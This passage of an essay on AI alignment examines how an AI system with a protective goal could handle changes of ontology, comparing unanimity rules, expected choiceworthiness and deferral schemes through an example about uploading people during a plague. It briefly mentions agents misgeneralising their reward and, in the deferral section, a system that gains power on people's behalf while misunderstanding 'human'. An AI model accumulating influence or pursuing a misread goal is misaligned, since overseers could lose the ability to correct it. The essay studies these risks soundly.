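All these methods need a list of theories or models. Stuart Armstrong, who in 2011 graded the possible outcomes of ontological crises, has since worked on how an AI system could draw up such a list for its own goal. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that a model "splinters" when the features that defined a goal no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal to cases where this happens. He considers it central to AI alignment, and treats a change of ontology as an extreme case of something that also happens when we see a car in a new colour.

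Armstrong's group began with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". For a system rewarded for "happy" pictures, the expression and the word predict the reward equally well until it is shown a smiling face labelled "sad". The benchmark tests whether the system then produces several possible interpretations of its reward instead of silently choosing one. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, agents trained with the coin always at the far right kept running right and ignored the coin when somebody moved it. Armstrong thought that his group's methods could help there too, but had not yet extended them to such games.

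The list of candidates depends on the cases the system encounters or imagines, as an even simpler task shows. Each picture contains two handwritten digits, one above the other, and in training they are always both zeros or both ones. People notice two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but a computer could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If the system then sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits become the useful candidates. If it sees pictures in which the left and right halves of a digit don't match, other features become the useful candidates. Similarly, a system would have little reason to separate "the body is alive" from "the mind continues" until it had encountered or imagined a case like uploading.

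Armstrong suggests being conservative across the candidate ontologies, for example by adding up the logarithms of the value that each assigns to an outcome. Uploading leaves 99, 95 and 0 on the three views. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the third view alone still rules uploading out. But this method can allow an action that the unanimity rule forbids when a view implies only a partial loss. If the copies had dim feelings and the third view left 80 instead of 0, uploading would score slightly higher than doing nothing, which leaves 90 on every view. Adding logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the values, and 99 × 95 × 80 is about 752,000, compared with 729,000 for 90 × 90 × 90. The unanimity rule would still reject uploading, because a loss of 20 is far over the limit.

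Filan objects that some extrapolations are exact opposites. He wants his bank balance to be high. This could be extended to always wanting it high, or to wanting it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. After that point the two conflict completely, so there is no cautious compromise. Armstrong concedes that conservative methods don't really work for directly opposed values, and calls his combination a placeholder. But he would ignore a reversal unless something in a person's behaviour or preferences hinted at it. That seems right for bank balances, but it helps less with uploading, because someone who has only ever thought about ordinary deaths may have given no hint either way.

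### When no action passes

The most obvious problem with the unanimity rule is that it can leave no acceptable action. The longer the list of ontologies, the more likely each action is to be unacceptable under at least one of them, as happens in the plague example when shelters are impossible.

Some overcaution is unavoidable even if everybody agrees on what exists. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide which programs an AI system may run. It proves that, except in trivial cases, no such guardrail can block all dangerous programs and no safe ones. If one could, it would provide a general method for deciding whether any given program is dangerous, and no such method exists. A designer therefore has to accept either letting some dangerous programs run or blocking some safe ones. The result covers all possible programs, so it doesn't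 prevent people from establishing that a particular plan is safe.

The usual remedy for paralysis is a default action that the agent may take even if it fails the test. Bewley's default is the status quo, and Cohen and Hutter's is whatever the mentor decides. In the gambling experiment, the default is that the game ends.

A default can be better than an arbitrary choice. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension. If a well-meaning administrator has made the most common choice the default on the form, the employee may do well to accept it. They add that this can go wrong if everyone is copying everyone else. Accepting the default also works less well after an ontological revision, because the people who set it had never considered the new ontology. Their choice is therefore little evidence about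 whether the default is safe under that ontology. A human mentor can at least think about the new ontology, but may be just as unsure what uploading does to people.

### Which views deserve a veto

Under a strict unanimity rule, any one view on the list can block an action, however far-fetched the view is. If somebody adds the view that digging shelters will wake a spirit that destroys the world, digging shelters becomes unacceptable. Almost any action could be blocked this way, because one can invent a theory on which it is disastrous.

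A plausibility threshold solves this by ignoring views that are too improbable, as α and β do in the AI proposals. Gilboa and colleagues suggest a similar change to maxmin, using a smaller set of probability assignments, and compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics. The agent then needs at least rough probabilities after all. Since no observation bears on which view of uploading is true, these probabilities depend entirely on the agent's starting assumptions and on philosophical argument. A threshold also makes small differences in probability decisive. If it is set at 1%, a view with a probability of 1.1% can veto any action, while one with 0.9% is ignored.

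The result of applying a threshold can also depend on how finely the agent divides up the views. Suppose it gives the three views of uploading probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. If α is 1%, all three have a veto. But philosophers could divide the third view into 20 versions, each with a different explanation of why the copies feel nothing and a probability of 0.5%. Every version now falls below the threshold, so uploading passes, although the agent still gives the third view a total probability of 10%. Cohen and Hutter's method avoids this mistake. An agent with a β of 95% keeps adding theories until they cover more than 95% of its belief, so it has to include 11 of the 20 versions, and any one of them is enough to veto uploading.

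### When inaction is dangerous

Doing nothing loses 10 on every view in the example, and a more dangerous plague would increase that loss. One advantage of the unanimity rule is that it holds inaction to the same limit as every other option. Bewley's rule doesn't, and neither does the 2026 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which measures only the harm an answer adds compared with withholding it. They say this assumes that withholding is the conservative option, and that a setting where withholding is risky needs a separate analysis. An agent that takes actions would need a conservative default.

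Still, there is a reason to measure losses relative to a default: on some ontologies, ordinary life already involves enormous losses. If the short-lived personites who suffer for other people's later benefit matter morally, every long-term plan wrongs huge numbers of them, and so does carrying on as usual. A fixed limit on losses would then rule out every action. Subtracting the losses that would happen anyway makes some actions acceptable again, but it also sets the default's loss to zero by definition, even if the default is to do nothing about a coming plague.

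If nothing passes, one could raise the limit until something does, which amounts to choosing by maxmin. But suppose the plague is 99% certain to kill everyone and shelters are impossible. Doing nothing now loses 99 on every view, while uploading still loses 1, 5 and 100 on the three views. Under maxmin, the agent should do nothing, because its worst loss is 99 and uploading's is 100. This would hold even if the agent thought it 98% likely that uploading preserves nearly all of the future's value, as long as the third view was just plausible enough to stay on the list. This seems to me a decisive objection to using worst-case reasoning for every decision, and a good reason to weigh the views by their probabilities when every option is bad. The unanimity rule can still be a sensible test when an option like the shelters is available.

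### Ontologies missing from the list

Requiring an action to be acceptable under every candidate ontology gives no protection if the true ontology isn't a candidate. The 2024 bound requires the true theory to have a non-zero initial probability, and Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model is in their agent's set. Both sets can be very large. Cohen and Hutter's could contain every model that a computer can simulate in a certain broad sense, far more than people could list. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, independent observations will still favour the theories closest to it in predicting the data. But a theory can predict the data very well and still be wrong about which outcomes are harmful, as the theories about uploading show.

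In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so the usual method of averaging over possible futures is ill suited to comparing altruistic strategies. He proposes a version of expected value that allows for what we are unaware of, but argues that it is too imprecise to rank any strategy above another. A later summary, *Cluelessness*, concludes that impartial concern for all the consequences doesn't justify preferring any action to any other.

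In the plague example, this is like adding a fourth column for ontologies that nobody has thought of. If the loss from each action in that column could be anything between 0 and 100, no action, including the shelters, passes the unanimity rule. Under Bewley's rule, the governments would do nothing because no alternative is better in every column.

One reply is that the unknown consequences of different actions cancel out, since we have no reason to expect them to favour one action over another. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which action they favour isn't the same as knowing that they balance exactly. If we discovered a new possible consequence, it should change our expectations about the undiscovered ones, which would then no longer balance.

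Another option is to reject imprecise probabilities. A commenter on *Cluelessness* cites the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that probabilities should be sharp. Consider two bets on whether it will rain. The first wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. But someone who puts the chance of rain anywhere between 10% and 80%, and accepts a bet only if it looks good throughout that range, can turn down each bet and miss the certain gain. This is a problem for unanimity rules that consider one action at a time, but the argument doesn't show which sharp probability to give to an ontology that nobody has described.

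For a protective goal, I think it helps more to limit what the agent has to compare. An agent can be fairly sure that shelters will leave more people alive next year than doing nothing will, even if it can't say precisely how many would survive in either case, because people understand how infections spread and have kept them out of places before. Nobody has comparable grounds for saying how shelters will affect the value of the next million years. So DiGiovanni's argument is a much weaker objection to a goal about keeping people alive and free in the near future than to one about the value of the whole future.

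Cohen and Hutter's pessimism is also a partial defence, because it makes an agent wary of unprecedented events without anyone having to specify the danger. Uploading everyone has no precedent, while people have built shelters many times. But every action is unprecedented under some description, since nobody has ever built this shelter on this hill in this year. If the agent gives complicated models little initial weight, a model in which such a specific event leads to disaster will usually be too improbable to stop the agent from acting. However, which events are simple to describe depends on the concepts available. In an ontology that nobody has thought of yet, building shelters might be the first instance of something important, and so carry a risk that no precedent had revealed.

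## Can metaphysical uncertainty be treated like moral uncertainty?

An agent that weighs views by their probabilities doesn't have to give each one a veto. Philosophers have developed this approach mainly for moral theories, where people are unsure what is right rather than what exists.

### Averaging over theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. An option can have a different choiceworthiness on each moral theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of these figures, weighted by one's credence (degree of belief) in each theory:

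EC(a) = Σᵢ p(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a)

Here p(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a if that theory is true. MacAskill and his co-authors argue that people should choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by credence, whenever they can compare choiceworthiness across the theories.

One of their examples concerns Susan, a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would bring the human to a welfare level of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100. Half a dose each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Treating only the human is worth 50 on either theory. Treating only the chimpanzee is worth 0 or 100, so it also averages 50. Splitting the dose is worth 49 or 98, so it has the highest average,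 73.5, even though it isn't the best option on either theory.

In the plague example, suppose the AI system has a credence of 90% that uploaded people survive, 8% that conscious copies replace them, and 2% that the copies feel nothing. The expected loss from uploading everyone is

0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 0.9 + 0.4 + 2 = 3.3

Shelters lose 4 on every view and doing nothing loses 10, so their average losses are 4 and 10. Uploading is therefore the best option under averaging, whereas the shelters were the best option under the unanimity rule.

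The margin is narrow. Let c be the credence in the third view, and suppose any increase in it comes from the first. The expected loss from uploading is then

(0.92 − c) × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + c × 100 = 1.32 + 99c

This reaches 4 when c is 2.68/99, or about 2.7%. Above that, the system should build shelters.

Averaging also does much better than maxmin when shelters are impossible and the plague has a 99% chance of killing everyone. It leads us to choose uploading, which still loses 3.3, over doing nothing, which loses 99.

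But averaging has an odd effect on the definition of existential catastrophe. On the third view, uploading destroys all of the future's value, yet it removes only about 3% of the expected value. That is far below Greaves's threshold of 90%, so uploading doesn't qualify. The system would need a credence of about 90% in the third view before uploading met the definition. It seems better to apply the definition separately on each view and conclude that uploading has a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe.

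### Favourite theories and parliaments

A simpler policy is to act on whichever theory one finds most probable. This also selects uploading until the third view overtakes the first at 46%. But the result depends on how one counts theories, as it can with a plausibility threshold. If philosophers divided the first view into 20 versions with a credence of 4.5% each, the second view would be the most probable, at 8%. The system would then build shelters even though nobody had become less confident that people survive.

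Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman answer that two theories count as one if you are certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that most versions of a theory do differ in some rare case, so almost nobody would have much credence in their favourite. They imagine someone who is 98% confident that benefits to the worse off matter more, but splits that confidence equally among 98 formulas for how much more, at 1% each. If her remaining 2% is in utilitarianism, on which only the total benefit matters, then utilitarianism is her favourite theory and she has to follow it.

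One can avoid counting theories by choosing the option most likely to be right. Uploading is best on the first view and shelters are best on the other two, so this rule switches to shelters when c passes 42%. The rule doesn't consider how much is at stake. At 41% it would still upload everyone, accepting a 41% risk of losing everything to reduce the loss from 4 to 1 if the first view is true. It would also never let Susan split the dose. In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reject both rules in favour of what they call comparativism, the view that probabilities and magnitudes both matter.

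Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He called this a metaphor and conceded that it was under-determined. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea and favours proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In a parliament of 100, the 90 delegates for the first view would vote for uploading and the other 10 for shelters, so shelters would have a 10% chance of winning.

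Bargaining could raise that chance. If the parliament uploads everyone instead of building shelters, the third view's two delegates lose 96 by their own reckoning, while the 90 delegates for the first view gain only 3. The two would therefore give up a lot on other issues for votes on this one. This approach is attractive because each delegate compares outcomes only by the standards of a single view. But two delegates may not have enough to offer, and if uploading is the only issue, they have nothing to trade.

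### One kind of uncertainty or two?

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should deal with uncertainty in the same way whatever they are uncertain about. They imagine someone who is certain that eating a person would be wrong but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether she lacks information about what chickens experience or a moral view about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

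An agent that is unsure about uploading may similarly not know whether it lacks a fact about the copies or a view about which facts matter.

It seems reasonable to assign probabilities to metaphysical claims even if, like moral claims, they are necessarily true or necessarily false. One objection is that there is no such thing as the chance that a claim of this kind is true. MacAskill and colleagues answer a similar objection with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit is already fixed, but anyone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for the bet. Applying this reply to metaphysics requires a change to Greaves's formula, in which V assigns values to possible worlds. If a perfect copy of a mind necessarily has feelings, there is no possible world in which the copy lacks them. The formula therefore has to include worlds that are in fact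 impossible but that the agent can't rule out.

If one value function V covers all of these worlds, the uncertainty is ordinary factual uncertainty. Suppose V counts happy lives. The second and third views then differ on the factual question of whether the copies feel anything, and the agent can average over both views as it would over weather forecasts.

The difference between the first and second views is harder to classify. Someone who agrees with Parfit could say that both describe the same events and differ only about whether it matters if the person who wakes up is you. Illusionists would add that whether the copies feel anything is partly a question of what to care about. An agent unsure about illusionism is therefore also unsure which kind of uncertainty it has.

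The chicken argument supports averaging in either case. But if each ontology has its own value function, perhaps because engineers translated the protective goal into each ontology separately, the functions may not share a unit.

### Comparing units

The percentages in the table conceal this problem. Each is a fraction of what the future is worth on one view, which is all that the unanimity rule needs. To average them is to assume that the future is worth the same on every view. If it is worth k times as much on the third view as on the others, the expected losses are

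- uploading: 0.9 + 0.4 + 2k
- shelters: 3.92 + 0.08k

With k equal to 1, uploading wins as before. Once k passes about 1.36, shelters win.

In this case there is a natural way to set k, because people who hold the three views can agree on the value of a happy human life and disagree only about who has one. If machines never feel anything, as the third view holds, digital people add nothing to the value of the future. If nine-tenths of future people would be digital, the future is worth a tenth as much on the third view as on the others, so k is 0.1. Uploading then loses 1.5 on average and shelters lose 3.9, and the decision would change only if credence in the third view reached about 21%, rather than 2.7%.

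MacAskill and colleagues reason similarly about two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only human welfare and one that counts the welfare of all sentient creatures. It is natural to assume that human welfare has the same value under both, which would mean that more is at stake under the second.

Other pairs of theories have no such common ground, even if they seem very similar. Suppose that on one theory a life is worth its length in years, and on another it is worth the square root of its length, which favours people who would otherwise die young. Nine more years of life are worth 9 on the first theory, whoever gets them. On the second, they are worth 1 for a 16-year-old (√25 − √16) and about 0.54 for a 64-year-old (√73 − √64). The exchange rate between the theories is therefore 9 to 1 if we set it using the younger person, but about 17 to 1 if we use the older one.

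MacAskill and colleagues think such theories may still be comparable, because choiceworthiness could be a quantity in its own right, like mass. We can ask whether one physical theory assigns an object more mass than another does, so perhaps we can compare choiceworthiness across theories in the same way. But the analogy with mass offers less support when the ontology changes. Whether a fast electron has more mass in Einstein's theory than in Newton's depends on whether "mass" means relativistic mass or proper mass.

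On their account, two theories that rank everything identically can still differ in how much is at stake. An agent that doesn't know the right units should therefore divide its credence among versions of each theory with different stakes. This can go wrong if the agent has no fixed unit. Suppose it thinks k is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1, an average of 5.05. Uploading then loses 1.3 + 2 × 5.05, or 11.4, and shelters lose 4.3, so shelters are better. But the agent could equally use the third view's units. The stakes on the other two views are then equally likely to be multiplied by 0.1 or 10, which again averages 5.05. Uploading loses 1.3 × 5.05 + 2, or about 8.6, and shelters lose 19.9, so uploading is better. The agent has the same beliefs in both calculations, so it needs some reason to hold one unit fixed, such as the value of a happy human life.

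### Giving each theory equal influence

For theories with no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The method rescales each theory's figures so that they all have the same variance, then averages them as usual. For the uploading table, with the three options weighted equally, the steps are:

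| | Uploaded people survive | Conscious copies replace them | The copies feel nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losses (uploading, shelters, nothing) | 1, 4, 10 | 5, 4, 10 | 100, 4, 10 |
| Mean loss | 5 | 6.33 | 38 |
| Standard deviation | 3.74 | 2.62 | 43.9 |
| Uploading minus shelters, in standard deviations | −0.80 | +0.38 | +2.19 |

A negative number in the last row favours uploading. With the original credences, the average is

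0.90 × (−0.80) + 0.08 × 0.38 + 0.02 × 2.19 = −0.65

so uploading wins easily. If extra credence in the third view comes from the first, the two options tie when

−0.80 × (0.92 − c) + 0.03 + 2.19c = 0

which gives a c of about 24%. Averaging the original losses put the switch at 2.7%.

The method aims to give equally probable theories equal influence. Ted Lockhart earlier tried to do this by giving every theory the same best and worst scores. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort all actions into two grades. They imagine someone who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. She has a 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Lockhart's method treats a lie under the second theory as being as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony under the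 first. She therefore must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the second theory falls to 0.000001%. Variance depends on how a theory's scores are spread across all the options, so equalising it reduces the influence of such a theory.

But the result can depend on an option that nobody wants. If doing nothing is impossible, only two options remain, and rescaling always puts them two standard deviations apart on each view. The method then picks the option that is more likely to be best, so it switches to shelters at a credence of 42% in the third view instead of 24%. At 30%, the system would build shelters if it could also do nothing, and upload everyone if it couldn't. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this kind of inconsistency. The alternative is to rescale over every conceivable option, which they think nobody could do in practice.

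They also don't intend the method for theories that have a common unit. It would make human lives less valuable on a theory that counts all sentient creatures than on one that counts only humans, simply because more is at stake on the first. The views of uploading seem to have a common unit too, at least where they disagree about who can feel, which is a good reason not to rely on the 24% figure.

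### When an extreme view takes over

Suppose the system moves 0.01% of its credence from the first view to a fourth, on which the copies suffer horribly without showing it and uploading loses 1,000,000. This is 10,000 times as bad as losing the whole future. The expected loss from uploading becomes

3.3 − 0.0001 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 103.3

or about 103. If shelters still lose 4 on the fourth view, they now win by a wide margin, although the system is 99.99% sure that this view is false. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

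Personites are an example that nobody designed for this purpose. Someone with a one-in-a-million credence that personites count separately would have to treat one headache in the middle of a long life as about 214 headaches.

The problem is worse if a theory involves infinite values. MacAskill and colleagues consider a man who could save lives by lying but has a 1% credence that lying is infinitely wrong, so the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity. But he should also have some credence that failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, which makes the expected choiceworthiness of not lying minus infinity as well. If he has some credence in infinite value on both sides of a choice, the expected values are undefined. MacAskill and colleagues don't think he can avoid the problem by giving such theories zero credence, since he can imagine evidence that would change his mind.

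Their main reply is that the same thing happens with ordinary facts. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would have pretended that the end of the world would be less bad if Teller was right. They suggest that whatever solves the problem for facts will probably solve it for moral theories too.

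This is a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose now. Physicists could check Teller's idea, whereas nobody knows how to check whether a copy is secretly in agony. There may also be an equally extreme view on the other side. If the system moves another 0.01% of its credence to a fifth view, on which failing to upload loses 1,000,000, the expected losses are about 103.3 for uploading and 104.0 for shelters, so uploading is again the better choice. But if the fourth view has a credence of 0.0101% instead of 0.01%, a difference too small for anyone to estimate, uploading loses about 104.3 and shelters are better.

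Variance normalisation removes the effect by discarding the size of the loss. On the fourth view, uploading and shelters are 2.12 standard deviations apart, slightly less than on the third, so a loss of 1,000,000 has slightly less influence than a loss of 100. Another remedy is to cap all losses at 100. The fourth view then adds only about 0.01 to the expected loss, but the system would treat a future of endless torture as no worse than extinction. MacAskill and colleagues add that agents with capped values make bizarre choices near the cap.

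### Views on which nothing matters

A view on which every option is equally good does not affect the ranking. If the system assigns a 50% chance to the view that nothing matters, the expected losses fall to 1.65, 2 and 5, and uploading still comes first. A system whose V counts only felt pleasure and pain would therefore still try to stop a plague even if it were 99% certain of illusionism, because only the remaining 1% would affect its ranking.

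But the diamond-making agent went wrong by ranking its options this way, because its utility function gave every quantum world a value of zero, which was a mistake in translation. Averaging can't distinguish an ontology on which nothing matters from one on which the agent has failed to find the things that matter, so the agent still needs a good translation.

Variance normalisation has trouble with views that are close to indifferent. It leaves a view unchanged if all the options are exactly equal, since it would otherwise divide by zero, but it scales up even the smallest difference. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a man, Meursault, who gives up his values one at a time until he has none. We would naturally say that less and less matters on his view. But if we compare his successive views using variance normalisation, the total amount that matters stays the same until he gives up his last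 value, then drops to zero.

A nihilist might also say that options have no value at all, not even zero. MacAskill argued in 2013 that any credence in this kind of nihilism would make the whole calculation undefined, because an average is undefined if any of its terms is. The medieval benefactor's trustees faced a similar choice between recording zero souls saved and recording no number.

The book treats this as a problem of incomparable values. Suppose someone is 99.99% confident in utilitarianism and has a 0.01% credence that nobody's wellbeing can be compared with anyone else's. She can save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. On the second view, no number correctly states how much the headache matters relative to the lives, so one might try every number and see whether the answer changes. It does, because a large enough number makes the headache outweigh the lives even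 at a credence of 0.01%. MacAskill and colleagues propose applying variance normalisation to each way of filling in the number. The second view then has influence only in proportion to its credence, and she should save the lives. The same method could help an agent that suspects a merged group mind can't be compared in value with separate people.

### Can anyone trust the credences?

The decision about uploading depends on whether the credence in the third view is 2% or 3%. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. A system with a 2% credence in the third view is 98% certain that the copies feel something. If it is as overconfident as people are, c should be 30%, and uploading loses 1.32 + 99 × 0.30, or about 31, which is three times as bad as doing nothing.

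Psychologists could measure this overconfidence because they knew the answers to their questions. They can't measure it for theories of consciousness, and a system with reliable credences about facts that people can check might still be badly wrong about whether copies feel anything. If it can justify only a range of 1% to 5% for c, the expected loss from uploading lies between 2.3 and 6.3, and averaging doesn't settle whether to build shelters.

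### Should this kind of uncertainty guide action?

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, as MacAskill and colleagues present them, reject the whole approach. They hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how probable they think each one is. Weatherson argues that a good person cares about helping the needy or keeping promises, while an agent who hedges between theories cares about doing the right thing as such, which he considers a kind of fetishism.

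MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care about both. They also give the example of a doctor who thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases. Each disease has a drug that cures it completely but kills anyone who has the other disease, and a third drug almost cures either one. It would be reckless to give the patient one of the first two drugs, even if it turned out to be the right one.

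The charge of fetishism is much weaker when the uncertainty is about what exists. Someone who refuses to upload a city because the copies might feel nothing is worried about its residents, not her own moral record. Weatherson's objection has more force if two views agree on all the facts and differ only about what matters, as the first two views of uploading may. But he accepts that one can reasonably avoid an action because it might be cowardly, so he could presumably accept avoiding one because it might count as killing.

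Harman objects that people who do something terrible do not escape blame just because they sincerely believed it was right. MacAskill and colleagues agree that sincerity isn't enough, but think that someone who has done her best to find out the truth does have an excuse. If a government scanned its citizens to upload them, relying on a 2% estimate that it had made no effort to check, and they all died, an expected loss of 3.3 would be a poor defence.

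Critics also point out that one can be uncertain about how to handle uncertainty. Averaging recommends uploading and the unanimity rule recommends shelters. An agent unsure which rule to follow seems to need a further rule for choosing between them, then another if it is unsure of that one, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues answer that no human is actually uncertain at every level, and that any theory has to impose some principle on people whether or not they believe it. Engineers who build an AI system with a protective goal must choose that principle, and in the plague example their choice could determine whether everyone goes through the scanner.

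## Can the definition be left for later judges to settle?

Engineers could leave the choice of a rule for the scanner to people who will know more. Under this approach, called deferral, an AI system keeps people safe now, and later judges work out the full definition of a good or catastrophic future. In the plague example, the system would build shelters if it could, because survivors could still decide to upload themselves a century later, whereas the scanner destroys people's brains and can't be reversed.

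The medieval benefactor would have done better to tell his trustees to keep his money safe until scholars understood what people are, and then to let the scholars decide how to spend it. That instruction doesn't refer to souls, so discovering that there are none would not affect it. But it does refer to scholars, and the trustees must know what keeping something safe means.

### A chain of delegates

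Christiano and colleagues sketch a procedure for this in an appendix to their report on the vault. It relies only on the clear questions used in narrow elicitation. For example, anyone can say whether they would rather be the person who gets fed tomorrow or the one who misses a meal, even if nobody today has the concepts to judge whether some alien form of life matters morally.

The procedure starts with one person and a system that is considering many possible actions, each leading to a different future:

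1. The person asks the system about the people they could delegate to a day from now. One might be themselves if the system locks the front door tonight, and another themselves if it doesn't.
2. They pick the one they would most trust to decide. This will usually be a version of themselves, but it could be someone wiser, or even a machine.
3. That delegate picks another from the same set of futures, and so on. The delegates don't exist yet, so the system predicts what each would say.
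4. After many steps, the system takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Each delegate judges only what happens to the next one. The last delegate may have had centuries to learn, and so can judge the far future.

Whatever the last delegate values, they will probably be unhappy if humanity has lost its power to act. The system therefore doesn't have to predict centuries of philosophy in detail. It can keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use it.

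Christiano and colleagues say that the proposal depends on four assumptions:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy, even while the system carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for humans to work out what is good, and provide only the basics in the meantime.
- The system can reason about what people want, and what they will later say, at least as well as the report does.
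- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason about their situation equally well.

The first assumption is the most doubtful in an emergency. If the plague is almost certain to kill everyone and shelters are impossible, the system has to decide about uploading before any wiser delegate exists. Gaining influence is also dangerous, because a system that has misunderstood "human" could become very powerful before anyone discovers the mistake.

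### Predicting what humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI system should predict the wishes of humanity as a whole. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, so far as their wishes would then agree.

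Both proposals rely on predictions about wiser people. In the chain, each person approves the next after checking ordinary facts about them, whereas Yudkowsky's system extrapolates everyone's wishes using a rule that programmers have written.

One of Yudkowsky's examples involves a change of ontology. Fred plans to murder Steve and says this will protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. In the story, Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred really wants. The system can reach this conclusion by predicting how Fred would change, without finding a counterpart for "celestial being" in the new theory.

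The ancestor worshipper who discovers that there are no spirits is a harder case. If her response would depend on whom she happened to talk to that week, there is no single prediction to make. Yudkowsky calls such unpredictability "spread", and he calls contradictions among a person's wishes "muddle". If there is too much of either, the system should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

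He also wants an incomprehensible warning to count for more than an incomprehensible command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant successors will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. A system that followed this advice would be slow to upload anyone if our successors might object. That caution is valuable while there is time to wait, but it would not help people already dying of the plague.

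### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill would have real people do the thinking over a very long time. *What is existential security?* summarises Ord's strategy in three phases: make humanity safe from existential risks, hold a "long reflection" on what is worth pursuing, and then pursue it. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord says that we needn't discover the fundamental nature of goodness now, and only have to avoid the futures that are "clearly among the worst".

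*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of the idea. In one, MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an 80-year life. He would let AI systems contribute arguments but leave the judgements to humans, at least at first. Although he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts to find, he thinks it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it.

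More time may not be enough for later judges to settle the definition. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. The conditions in which people reflect could also affect their conclusions. Many altruists develop their values in response to urgent problems, and people in a world without such problems might come to care about different things.

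*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This concern is particularly strong when the judges need to learn what exists, since they may have to build things to find out. Creating an upload might be the best way to learn what uploads are like, but if the upload can suffer, its creators will have done something they can't undo.

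### How much is a better ontology worth?

Supporters of ontological longtermism would put discovery near the top of humanity's priorities. They compare our efforts to a walk guided by a compass that may be wrong. The true value of an action equals the value we expect from it, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between our direction and the right one. At 0 degrees we achieve everything we hope for, at 60 degrees half, and at 90 degrees nothing. Beyond 90 degrees we do harm. The benefactor may have been walking well off course, and a larger fortune would have taken him further without correcting his direction.

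On this model, discovery is worth much more to people who are badly wrong than to people who are nearly right. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 50 raises the true value from 50% of what we expect to 64%, while reducing it from 10 degrees to 0 adds less than 2 percentage points. Supporters think our angle is large, because earlier generations were wrong about souls, germs and the age of the universe. They would put more money into physics, cosmology, the study of consciousness and the foundations of ethics, though they think reducing existential risk probably still matters more.

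Nobody knows how to estimate the angle, so the formula is an illustration and can't yet guide spending. It also assumes that both directions lie in the same space. In a world without souls, the angle between "save souls" and the right direction is undefined until someone decides what saving souls corresponds to, which is the translation problem again.

Critics reply that we may be clueless about whether discovery does more good than harm. It could show people a better direction, or it could wrongly convince them that they had found one and make them more confident in doing something disastrous. Supporters can accept that we therefore can't claim discovery is good overall, and still prefer it to deliberate ignorance, since only discovery has ever changed what people are unaware of. This seems a good enough reason to keep later judges free to investigate, but not to rank discovery above nearly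 everything else.

### What counts as safe in the meantime?

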